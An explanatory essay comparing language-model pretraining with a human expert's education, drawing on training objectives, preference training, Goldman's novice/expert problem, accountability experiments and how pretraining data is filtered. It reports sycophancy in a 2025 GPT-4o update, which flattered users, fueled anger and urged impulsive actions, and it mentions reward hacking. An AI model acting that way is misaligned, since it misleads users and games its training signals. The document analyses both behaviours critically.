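# Is a Language Model's Pretraining Like an Expert's Independent Education?

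## The comparison and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers build it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text. Later stages turn it into an assistant, and some reward the model when a person or another model prefers its answer.

Similarly, a doctor who now depends on patients' online reviews learned that antibiotics do nothing for a cold years before meeting any of the reviewers. That knowledge came from lecturers, textbooks and hospital wards, and did not depend on what a future patient would enjoy hearing. A patient who wants antibiotics may get a prescription, but cannot change what the doctor was taught. A language model likewise takes in text about colds and antibiotics during pretraining, before an evaluator (the person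 or model whose judgment of an answer serves as a training signal) starts rating what it writes. If the likeness holds, the model's knowledge is audience-independent, meaning that its content does not depend on what the later listener or evaluator would like to hear. A model that tells people what they want to hear would then still have better information it could give them.

The likeness is a hypothesis, and one difference gives reason to be wary of it. Training on ratings normally changes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that hold what it has learned, whereas a patient's review does not change a doctor's memory. We need evidence to tell whether this training disturbs the model's medical knowledge.

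### What produces the signal at each stage

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining the model receives a run of tokens from a document and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that does come next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the quantity that pretraining minimizes is the average of these penalties over the training text. For one document of $N$ tokens, that average is

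$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, and $t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1}$ for the tokens before it. Pretraining lowers this loss across a collection of documents, $\mathcal{D}$. Suppose a pharmacology page contains the sentence "antibiotics do not kill viruses" and the model is predicting the last word. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave "viruses" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to make "viruses" more probable there.

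The loss formula contains a document and the model's probabilities, but no term for anyone's opinion. The model has not yet given an answer that anyone could rate. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows the same thing by rewriting the loss as a reward. The token that comes next in the text gets a positive reward, and every other token gets zero, even if it would make the continuation kinder or more popular.

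The loss has no term for truth either. If the page had claimed that antibiotics do kill viruses, the same arithmetic would have pushed the model toward that error. *PretrainRL* (2026) describes how the objective makes a model absorb factual knowledge from its documents along with their biases, such as how often each fact happens to appear. So learning independently of an audience doesn't make a model accurate. That independence is also less secure than the formula suggests, because people choose what goes into $\mathcal{D}$, sometimes by signs of popularity such as votes. Approval can therefore still affect training through the choice of text.

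Pretraining accounts for most of the work of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, states that pretraining gives a model "most of its knowledge"; the largest of the six was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that their 32-billion-parameter model, built at the Allen Institute for AI, took about 56 days to train, including about 47 days of pretraining in the broad sense.

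That broad sense includes mid-training, a late stage of pretraining that keeps the same loss but uses a smaller, selected mix of data. *K2-Horizon*'s mid-training covers about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data, including records of AI agents at work, already in the chat format that the finished assistant will use. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked-out reasoning into their 100-billion-token mix to prepare the model for what comes next. Medical schools do something similar when students practice consultations on actors. Patients aren't rating the students yet, but the need to treat patients later has begun to influence what the students are taught.

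The result is the base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, fills in George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tulu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush in a complete sentence, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. All the training that turns a base model into such an assistant is called post-training.

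Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. The model trains on example prompts paired with answers worth imitating. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for the project that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and their SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. Today, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the answers come from people or from existing models. The loss calculation barely changes from pretraining. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that put the small open model OLMo 2 1B through its later training stages, lists the next-token loss for both mid-training and SFT, with the SFT version counting only the assistant's tokens. A person who likes flattery will write flattering answers, and the model will copy them. But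 the model is still learning from finished text, and nobody scores what it writes itself.

In preference training, the model produces two or more answers to one prompt and an evaluator judges which is better. In Ouyang and colleagues' version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer a labeler would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model toward answers that the reward model scored highly. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) skip the separate reward model and raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The evaluator can also be a language model. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested several as judges, found little difference among the best of them, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. People are still involved,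 and Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. In every variant, the label records which answer an evaluator preferred, so accuracy helps an answer win when the evaluator can spot mistakes, but otherwise a correct answer and a confident error compete on presentation.

*Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the evaluator with an automatic check. A program compares the final number in a solution with the known answer, or tests whether a response obeys a stated constraint. In *Tulu 3*, a correct response scored 10 and an incorrect one scored 0, across roughly 30,000 prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes similar rules for mathematics, code and logic, with a second reward for putting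 the reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this reasoning training because a model can find outputs that score well without being good, a problem called reward hacking. The doctor's nearest equivalent is a licensing exam with an answer key.

Of all these stages, only preference training rewards approval itself, but real pipelines mix the signals. A revised version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that DeepSeek-R1's last stage added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based ones. OpenAI's list of considerations for its reward signals ranges from whether answers are correct to whether users like them. Rubric-based rewards, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) sets beside RLHF and RLVR, are a borderline case. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, and a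 model judges each one. Some criteria, such as "names the correct drug", are close to tests of correctness, while others, such as "has a reassuring tone", are close to measures of approval.

### Three claims in one comparison

To liken pretraining to an expert's independent education is to make three claims at once:

1. The independence claim: approval did not shape what the model learned in pretraining.
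2. The retention claim: later training leaves that knowledge in place.
3. The expression claim: what the model says still reflects the knowledge it has.

Each can fail while the other two hold. Independence would fail, for example, if developers filled the pretraining text with the most upvoted answers on internet forums. While collecting example answers for fine-tuning, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem on a small scale, reporting in *LIMA* that witty or sarcastic Reddit comments often get more votes than serious and informative ones. A model pretrained on such material would learn the crowd-pleasing reply about colds from the outset. Later training might preserve that reply, and the model might repeat it faithfully to every user. Retention and expression would both be intact, but an audience's preferences would still have shaped the model's knowledge, as if a medical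 student's future patients had picked the textbooks.

InstructGPT may be an example of failed retention. After RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues found that their models did worse than the original GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", and greatly reduced it by mixing further updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The lower scores alone don't show whether the models lost abilities. RLHF may have overwritten some of what GPT-3 could do, in which case the scores accurately reflected a reduced ability. But the ability may also have survived and only stopped showing up in the format the tests required, which would be a failure of expression instead.

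The most recognizable failure of expression is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release.

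Two details of the episode suggest that the model had not simply become ignorant. OpenAI's evaluations before release, which covered mathematics and coding among other things, had generally looked good. The company also began its fix by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Such an edit doesn't change the weights, so it can help only if the model is still capable of better behavior. These details don't prove that the model had a sounder answer available each time it flattered someone, but they fit the pattern of the doctor who knows that antibiotics will not help and prescribes them anyway.

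The distinction affects how the problem can be fixed. If the model still has the knowledge but doesn't express it, a different prompt or reward may bring it back out. If the model has lost the knowledge, it needs to be taught again. And if the model picked up the audience's tastes during pretraining, there may be no better-informed judgment to recover.

### Elicitation and reshaping

Post-training changes how a model behaves, and the retention and expression claims both depend on whether that change is elicitation or reshaping. Elicitation means getting a model to reliably show knowledge or abilities it already has. Reshaping means changing a model's knowledge, abilities or tendencies in what it outputs, beyond bringing out what was already there. Lambert's example of the 2006 president looks like elicitation, since George W. Bush appears in both outputs and the post-trained model only presents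 the fact more usefully.

Most cases are harder to classify, and Li and Liu (2026) propose a criterion in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. The word "practically" matters because a language model gives some tiny probability to a great many strings of tokens, so strictly speaking almost nothing it writes after training is new. Suppose a base model reaches the right diagnosis once in two hundred attempts and, after training, nine times in ten. Li and Liu would class this as elicitation despite the large improvement, because a few hundred samples from the base model could have turned up the diagnosis. Now suppose the diagnosis depends on a long series of improbable steps that ordinary sampling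 practically never completes. If training uses search, tools or feedback on the intermediate steps to get the model there, they would call it capability creation, because it expands the model's accessible support.

The name of a training method is not enough to tell whether it will teach a model new behavior or amplify behavior the model already had. SFT is known for mere imitation, but demonstrations from a stronger model can teach behavior that the trained model would never have produced by itself. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly add a penalty for straying from the starting model. When that penalty is strong, training may do little more than amplify what the model already did occasionally, despite the method's reputation for discovery.

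Reshaping includes erasing knowledge and reversing a disposition, as well as Li and Liu's capability creation. If a base model gives the honest answer nine times in ten and the flattering one once, and training reverses those odds, the model gains no new capability, but its users get different advice.

The best-known general position on the side of elicitation is the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues, who named it, hold that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". Post-training, which they call alignment, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write like a forum thread, an encyclopedia or an exam paper, and post-training selects the helpful assistant from that range. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough, and tested this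 with 1,000. Lambert holds a related view called "elicitation theory", in which the base model sets the ceiling and the job of post-training has been to reach it. Lambert leaves open whether reinforcement learning on a much larger scale also teaches new abilities.

How strong a claim the hypothesis makes depends on how its terms are defined. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" were never precisely defined, so supporters and critics have often measured different things. Some critics, for instance, assume that a model which already contains the knowledge for a task should reach its best performance after very little training, and they count continued improvement with more training as a refutation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead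 ask how long a program has to be to perform a task well, with and without access to the pretrained model. They read the hypothesis as claiming that, with access to the model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

Even in its original wording, the hypothesis covers only part of the comparison with an expert's education. If alignment teaches only formats, the model keeps its knowledge from pretraining, which is the retention claim. This does not establish the independence claim, because knowing that a model learned something in pretraining does not tell us what shaped the text it learned from. It also does not establish that the model will express what it knows. A model may pick up a habit of agreeing with the user from its pretraining documents, and post-training could select that habit as readily as any other, even if the model has kept all its medical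 knowledge.

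## Human experts: what independence from an audience is worth

A patient who hears that antibiotics will not help usually cannot check the pharmacology. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) studied a harder case, in which two apparent experts disagree and a layperson has to decide which one to believe. He calls this the novice/expert problem. Socrates raises a version of it in Plato's *Charmides* when he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman argues that novices can sometimes have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves.

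Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. The expert must also know a substantial amount in absolute terms and be able to apply that knowledge to new questions. Reputation is not part of the definition, so a doctor who is wrong about colds is not an expert on them, even if patients give the doctor good reviews.

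This may be too generous. In *Experts*, Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician for a friend. Whenever someone asks Max a question, the friend immediately supplies the answer. Max ends up with many true beliefs but still isn't a mathematician. Grundmann would therefore require experts to have more evidence than most people, reason from it better, and be competent as a result. A language model that could only repeat its pharmacology textbooks would be in Max's position. Max's answers would still be audience-independent as long as the friend's were, so a source can have this kind of independence without expertise of its own.

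Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licenses;
4. signs of interests or biases that could distort an expert's views;
5. the experts' track records.

Arguments are hard to use because a novice can rarely check their premises. Goldman suggests watching whether one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching. Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice who has watched several such predictions come true has reason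 to trust the forecaster, and some reason to trust the people the forecaster trained. Similarly, a doctor's medical education reassures patients who cannot inspect what the doctor learned, because they can trust that it came from people whose treatments worked.

### When a second opinion counts

The patient could also ask another doctor, but how much the second opinion adds depends on how that doctor arrived at it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru's view learns nothing more when a thousand followers agree with it.

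Goldman makes the point with probabilities. Let $H$ be the claim that antibiotics will not help, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two doctors' each believing it. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing that evidence if $H$ is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if $H$ is false. For the two beliefs together, the ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}$$

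The left-hand factor is the value of the first doctor's belief alone, and the right-hand factor is what the second doctor adds. If the second doctor blindly follows the first, both probabilities in the right-hand factor equal 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. The same happens if the second doctor goes along with the first only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that the rate is the same whether the first doctor is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". For the second opinion to add weight, we need

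$$P(Y\mid X,H)>P(Y\mid X,\neg H)$$

Suppose the first doctor's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a colleague agrees 80% of the time whether the first doctor is right or wrong, the colleague's agreement leaves the ratio at 4. If the colleague agrees 80% of the time when the first doctor is right but only 20% of the time when the first doctor is wrong, agreement raises the ratio to 16. A colleague could become this discriminating by running separate tests or by looking for flaws in the first doctor's reasoning.

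So a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of dependent ones. Goldman adds that experts who have never influenced each other often learned from the same third person. Similarly, language models trained on overlapping text may share errors.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumors are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defense of counting heads.

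Someone who purely defers can still add evidence about a claim they have never thought about, at least through their choice of whom to follow. Suppose a patient thinks it equally likely that a doctor is right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. The doctor's word then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now the patient learns that a colleague, who defers to 80% of the good doctors and 20% of the poor ones, defers to this one. The ratio rises to about 4.6, although the colleague has never examined the patient. This is consistent with Goldman's formula, because the colleague is more likely to agree with the doctor when the claim is true than when it is false.

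### Independence from the listener

Goldman's principle concerns the independence of sources from one another. The comparison between pretraining and an expert's education requires a source to be independent of its listener. A source can have either kind of independence without the other. A medical student who learns everything from a single textbook depends entirely on that book and not at all on future patients. Two doctors who trained on different continents and have never met may still both tell their patients whatever those patients want to hear.

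Of Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts, their interests and biases bear most closely on independence from an audience. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions about the drug, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may have paid for trials of more promising drugs. Still, a reader should give less weight to a favorable report when its sponsor wanted one.

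When an expert sometimes says what the audience wants to hear, welcome statements become weaker evidence, and a simple example shows by how much. Suppose a doctor privately reaches the right answer to yes-or-no questions 90% of the time. In 30% of consultations, regardless of the truth, the doctor ignores that answer and says what the patient would like to hear. If the welcome answer is true, the doctor gives it with probability $0.7\times0.9+0.3=0.93$. If it is false, the doctor still gives it with probability $0.7\times0.1+0.3=0.37$. The likelihood ratio of a welcome statement is therefore 0.93/0.37, or about 2.5. The ratio for an unwelcome statement is 0.63/0.07, or 9, the same as if the doctor never tried to please anyone. A patient who starts out thinking both answers are equally likely should end up about 72% confident in good news and 90% confident in bad news.

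In general, if the doctor's private accuracy is $a$ and the share of consultations spent pleasing the patient is $s$, then

$$\text{LR}_{\text{welcome}}=\frac{(1-s)a+s}{(1-s)(1-a)+s},\qquad \text{LR}_{\text{unwelcome}}=\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Better education raises $a$, but it can't make up for a large $s$. If a doctor's private judgment is never wrong, but the doctor says whatever pleases the patient in 30% of consultations, the ratio for welcome statements is only 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

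A desire to please can also destroy the independence between sources that Goldman cares about. Two such doctors might form independent private judgments but give in to the patient on the same occasions, perhaps because the same patients intimidate both. If both give the welcome answer, their joint ratio is 0.867/0.307, or about 2.8, barely more than one provides alone. If both give the unwelcome answer, the ratio is 81.

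These numbers don't depend on when the audience's influence came in. Suppose the doctor is now perfectly candid, but went to a medical school that taught the welcome answer to 30% of questions regardless of the evidence. The patient would face the same ratios, 2.5 and 9, and couldn't tell from a statement alone whether the doctor was being tactful or had been taught to believe it. A doctor who learned the truth but is being tactful may speak frankly once the pressure to please is gone, such as with a colleague or under oath, and the ratio for welcome statements then returns to 9. It stays at 2.5 for a doctor whose education was designed to please.

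For simplicity, the example assumes that the patient knows which answer the doctor thinks would be welcome, and that the doctor is equally willing to please whether or not that answer is true. A doctor who tried to please only on harmless matters would deserve more trust on serious ones.

### Is human schooling independent of its audience?

Students are an audience for their teachers. Many American colleges use students' ratings of professors in decisions about promotion and tenure, which gives professors a reason to care about being liked. In describing how human experts learn, we have so far assumed that teachers and textbook writers don't consider approval.

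The United States Air Force Academy is an unusually good place to test whether students give high ratings to the professors they learn most from. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used records of 421 professors and of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigns students to sections of its core courses, so good students cannot crowd into a popular professor's class. All sections of a course have the same syllabus and exams. In mathematics, one professor grades the first question for every student, another grades the second, and so on. Even students who hated introductory calculus must take later courses that build on it.

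Carrell and West could therefore measure each calculus professor's effect on students' results in calculus and in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. They call the effect on later results "deep learning" (unrelated to neural networks). They ranked the professors on both effects and on students' ratings of how effectively the instructor had helped them learn. The ratings correlated at 0.36 with the effect on calculus results and at −0.31 with the effect on later results. The professor who ranked last for deep learning ranked sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results. More experienced professors tended to produce worse results in calculus and better results in later courses.

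These effects are small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' scores, in calculus or later on, by about 5% of a standard deviation. Carrell and West found the negative link between ratings and later learning for all six rating questions they report, but three of the results were significant only at the looser 10% level. An earlier version of their paper, which also covered other subjects, concluded more cautiously that ratings predict later achievement poorly.

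Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught more closely to the calculus exam, which all the professors could see in advance. They did not show that professors taught worse in order to be liked. If their suggestion is right, there is reason to be wary of teaching to an answer key as well as teaching for approval, since teaching that raised scores on a test with correct answers did not reliably prepare students for the next course.

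The cadets who rated their calculus professors were students, not the people who would later fly in aircraft the cadets had helped design. The cadets also could not change the required material, because the syllabus and exam were fixed. Their approval could still affect how deeply a professor taught the material and, through promotion, who taught it. This weakens the independence of human schooling, but less than a curriculum written by future customers would.

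### What people do when they must answer to an audience

Experts face an audience once their education ends. Psychologists have studied the effects of an audience as accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify one's views to somebody. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all.

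Participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating a position in half of the conditions, and after stating it in the other half. Tetlock and colleagues then scored the written thoughts for complexity. A one-sided argument scored 1, and people scored higher if they recognized competing considerations and connected them. Both scales in the table run from 1 to 7, and a higher attitude score indicates a more liberal position.

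| Expected listener | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, position stated first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People who wrote their thoughts first moved toward the listener's views when they knew them. When they didn't, they stayed near their usual position but thought in more complex ways, apparently preparing for objections from any side. People who had already stated a position hardly varied their attitudes with the listener, and expecting a conversation made their thinking simpler. Tetlock and colleagues call this "defensive bolstering", in which people spend their effort finding reasons why they were right.

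The listener also affected which thoughts people wrote down in notes they had been told would be confidential. Participants who expected a liberal listener listed 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, compared with 0.78 among those who expected no listener. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the thoughts listed, the shift in attitudes became smaller but did not disappear. So people seem to have conformed partly because different considerations came to mind and partly because they tailored their answers. A human expert's private judgment may be less sheltered from the audience than the example of the tactful doctor suggests.

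The people who stated a position first are not good stand-ins for experts who learned their subject before meeting an audience, because they, like the other participants, had heard about the listener before choosing a position. The experiment also dealt with political opinions, which can't be graded as right or wrong, so we can't learn from it whether knowledge protects people from conforming. It does show that resisting an audience is not the same as being accurate, since the people who held their ground also thought less carefully.

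*Do the Right Thing* describes a similar effect among working professionals. Account managers, researchers and creative staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasize what was acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

Accountability can help in the right conditions. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people who expected to justify themselves gave less weight to first impressions and were less overconfident. But such benefits seem to be the exception. According to an Atlantic interview excerpted by the Association for Psychological Science, this research found that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical. Preference training looks more like the unfavorable case, in which people know their listener's views,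 because the model learns what its evaluators prefer.

The audience's wishes aren't fixed either, so an expert who wants approval can try to change what the audience approves of. Tetlock pointed out in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that leaders who answer to voters have more resources for manipulating voters' views than voters have for resisting.

### Judging a chatbot as one would judge an expert

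Several philosophers have asked whether the ways people judge human sources also work for chatbots. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five: the authority of the source, whether it sounds like an expert, whether the claim is plausible, whether the source is right about things one already knows, and whether other sources agree. Magnus argues that none of them works well for chatbots, and the reasons often have to do with how people normally become experts.

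A person who learns to talk like a physicist usually picks up some physics along the way, so fluency is a modest sign of knowledge. Because a language model trains directly on how physicists write, Magnus concludes that its fluency is no evidence of whether it is right. Testing a source on familiar material also works better with a human expert, because it would be a strange coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where one's own does. Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known philosophical argument about scientific risk quite well but badly garbled a related, obscure idea called the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. In one answer, it credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, though neither Popper nor Lewis appears in the thesis's name.

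Magnus ran these tests on ChatGPT 3.5 up to the end of 2023, and they are a poor guide to what current models know, partly because chatbots can now look things up. The more durable point is that an educated human's signals of competence are trustworthy because of how human education usually works. Anyone who relies on the same signals from a language model is assuming that its training is comparable.

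Magnus also doubts that human feedback can solve the problem, because feedback only adjusts weights that the model developed in earlier training. This is close to the retention claim, since Magnus agrees that what the model learned first survives. But Magnus thinks the model learned only how people talk about the world.

*The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026), a master's thesis, is more favorable. DuVall collects eleven criteria for a credible expert from Goldman and later philosophers, and argues that a language model can in principle meet eight of them, including a good track record, approval from established experts, the ability to teach and an awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. The three exceptions are skill in debate, freedom from bias and selection by the scientific community. Skill in debate doesn't show that a model is an expert, because a model can produce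 a reply to any objection, good or bad. DuVall also holds that no model can be free of the biases in its training text.

One of the eight, agreement with the expert consensus, counts less in a model's favor than DuVall thinks. DuVall explains that models tend to agree with the consensus because it is well represented in their training text. On Goldman's principle, that is a reason to give the agreement little weight. A model that says antibiotics do not cure colds because thousands of doctors wrote so is passing on the doctors' evidence. This is useful to someone who hasn't heard from the doctors, but it isn't an additional opinion to count alongside theirs.

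DuVall nonetheless denies that a model is credible as an ordinary source of testimony, the way a neighbor is when telling you what time the fireworks start. This may be because the criteria for experts mostly concern results, while everyday trust also depends on how a person came to believe something. DuVall compares two laboratories with equally accurate findings, where one does careful science and the other consults a magic 8-ball. Or it may be because people reasonably worry about the motives of the companies that own the models. If a company trains a model partly to keep its customers happy, that worry is about independence from the listener.

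Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, raises a more basic objection that applies to both human experts and chatbots. Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria pick out better experts, but argues that novices can't apply them deeply enough when a dispute is serious. One criterion is agreement among experts. People who reject mainstream climate science often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute the consensus to groupthink. To answer them, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists depend on one another and how much of that dependence is healthy. It takes an expert to judge this, because scientists in every field rely on colleagues whose work they cannot repeat, and the right amount of reliance differs from field to field.

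Track records have the same weakness. A driver can tell whether new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. In Levy's view, people use such criteria to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones. How well this works depends on whether the original sources were good.

Evaluators in preference training face the novice/expert problem with especially little evidence. A patient choosing between two doctors can ask where each of them trained. But when two answers come from the same model, they share a track record, a maker and a set of commercial interests, so evaluators can't use any of these to choose between them. They can judge only by the text of the answers, including the smoothness that Goldman warned about.

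## How votes, links and quality scores choose the pretraining text

People have often rated the text used in pretraining, even though nobody rates the model's answers at that stage. The web holds far more text than developers want, so they keep only some of it, and many of their selection methods rely on a record of what somebody liked. This matters for the claim of independence, that approval did not shape what the model learned in pretraining. For example, before a model can train on a web page explaining that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) has to fetch it. The page then has to pass a quality filter, a rule or classifier that determines which documents enter the pretraining text.

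### Links decide what the crawler collects

Many developers get web pages for pretraining from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, cites a Mozilla Foundation report in which 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of the archive. The archive is only a sample of the web. An average monthly crawl contains about 3 billion pages (Nagel, 2023, *Common Crawl*), which link to more than 25 billion addresses. The crawler can't visit them all, so it has to prioritize.

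Since 2017 that order has come mainly from harmonic centrality, which Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, explains as a measure of how close a site is to all other sites. A direct link from another site counts most, and an indirect connection counts less the longer it is. In the standard formula, the score of site $x$ is

$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

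where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $y$ to site $x$. Sites with no path to $x$ add nothing. If 1,000 sites link directly to a medical charity and another 10,000 can reach it in two steps, they give it 1,000 + 10,000/2 = 6,000 points. The score then sets a quota. In 2022, by Nagel's figures, the limit was 35 million addresses for a top site and 1,000 for an obscure or new one.

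The approval at this stage comes from people who run websites. A link usually means that one of them thought a page was worth pointing to, but not necessarily that they agreed with it. A link from a doctor debunking a page counts as much as a link from a fan. Some links, such as those that load a font, are purely technical and reflect no opinion, and the first ranking that Common Crawl (2017) produced itself included them.

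The ranking helps keep out junk. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in more junk. But prominence is a coarse signal, since a famous tabloid can be as prominent as a famous hospital. It is also open to manipulation. Burns describes search marketers who now track their sites' centrality, hoping to get more of their pages into training data.

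### Reddit votes in GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes the training text for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The team wanted cleaner text than Common Crawl offered, but checking pages by hand would have cost too much, so they relied on the users of Reddit, a site where people post links and vote on them. They took every outside link with at least 3 karma, which is roughly up-votes minus down-votes. After they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, the 45 million links yielded slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, which they called WebText. They took karma as a sign that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", so a page could be included without being accurate.

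Reddit's voters were not representative of the public. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, note that 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. OpenAI never released WebText, so they examined an open replica and found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, about 1.5% each. So Reddit's voters were often choosing among articles that professional editors had already approved.

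With GPT-3, OpenAI extended this approval to pages that nobody had voted on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper (2020), describes a classifier that learned to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier then gave each Common Crawl page a score $s$ between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the favored sources. The filter compared the score with a random threshold, so that a few low-scoring pages would still get in. As Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, sets out the method, a single parameter $\alpha$ controls how strict the filter is, and the probability of keeping a page works out as

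$$P(\text{keep}\mid s)=(2-s)^{-\alpha}$$

OpenAI set $\alpha$ to 9. This gave a page with a score of 0.9 a 42% chance of getting in, a page with 0.5 a chance of under 3%, and a page with 0 about a 1 in 500 chance. The filter cut 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes, discarding about 98.7% of it. An unknown pharmacist's page about colds could get in if its wording resembled pages that Reddit users, encyclopedia editors or publishers had approved.

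OpenAI also drew on some sources more often than their size would suggest:

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of collected tokens | Share of training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2, an enlarged WebText | 19 | 4% | 22% |
| Two collections of books | 67 | 13% | 16% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 1% | 3% |

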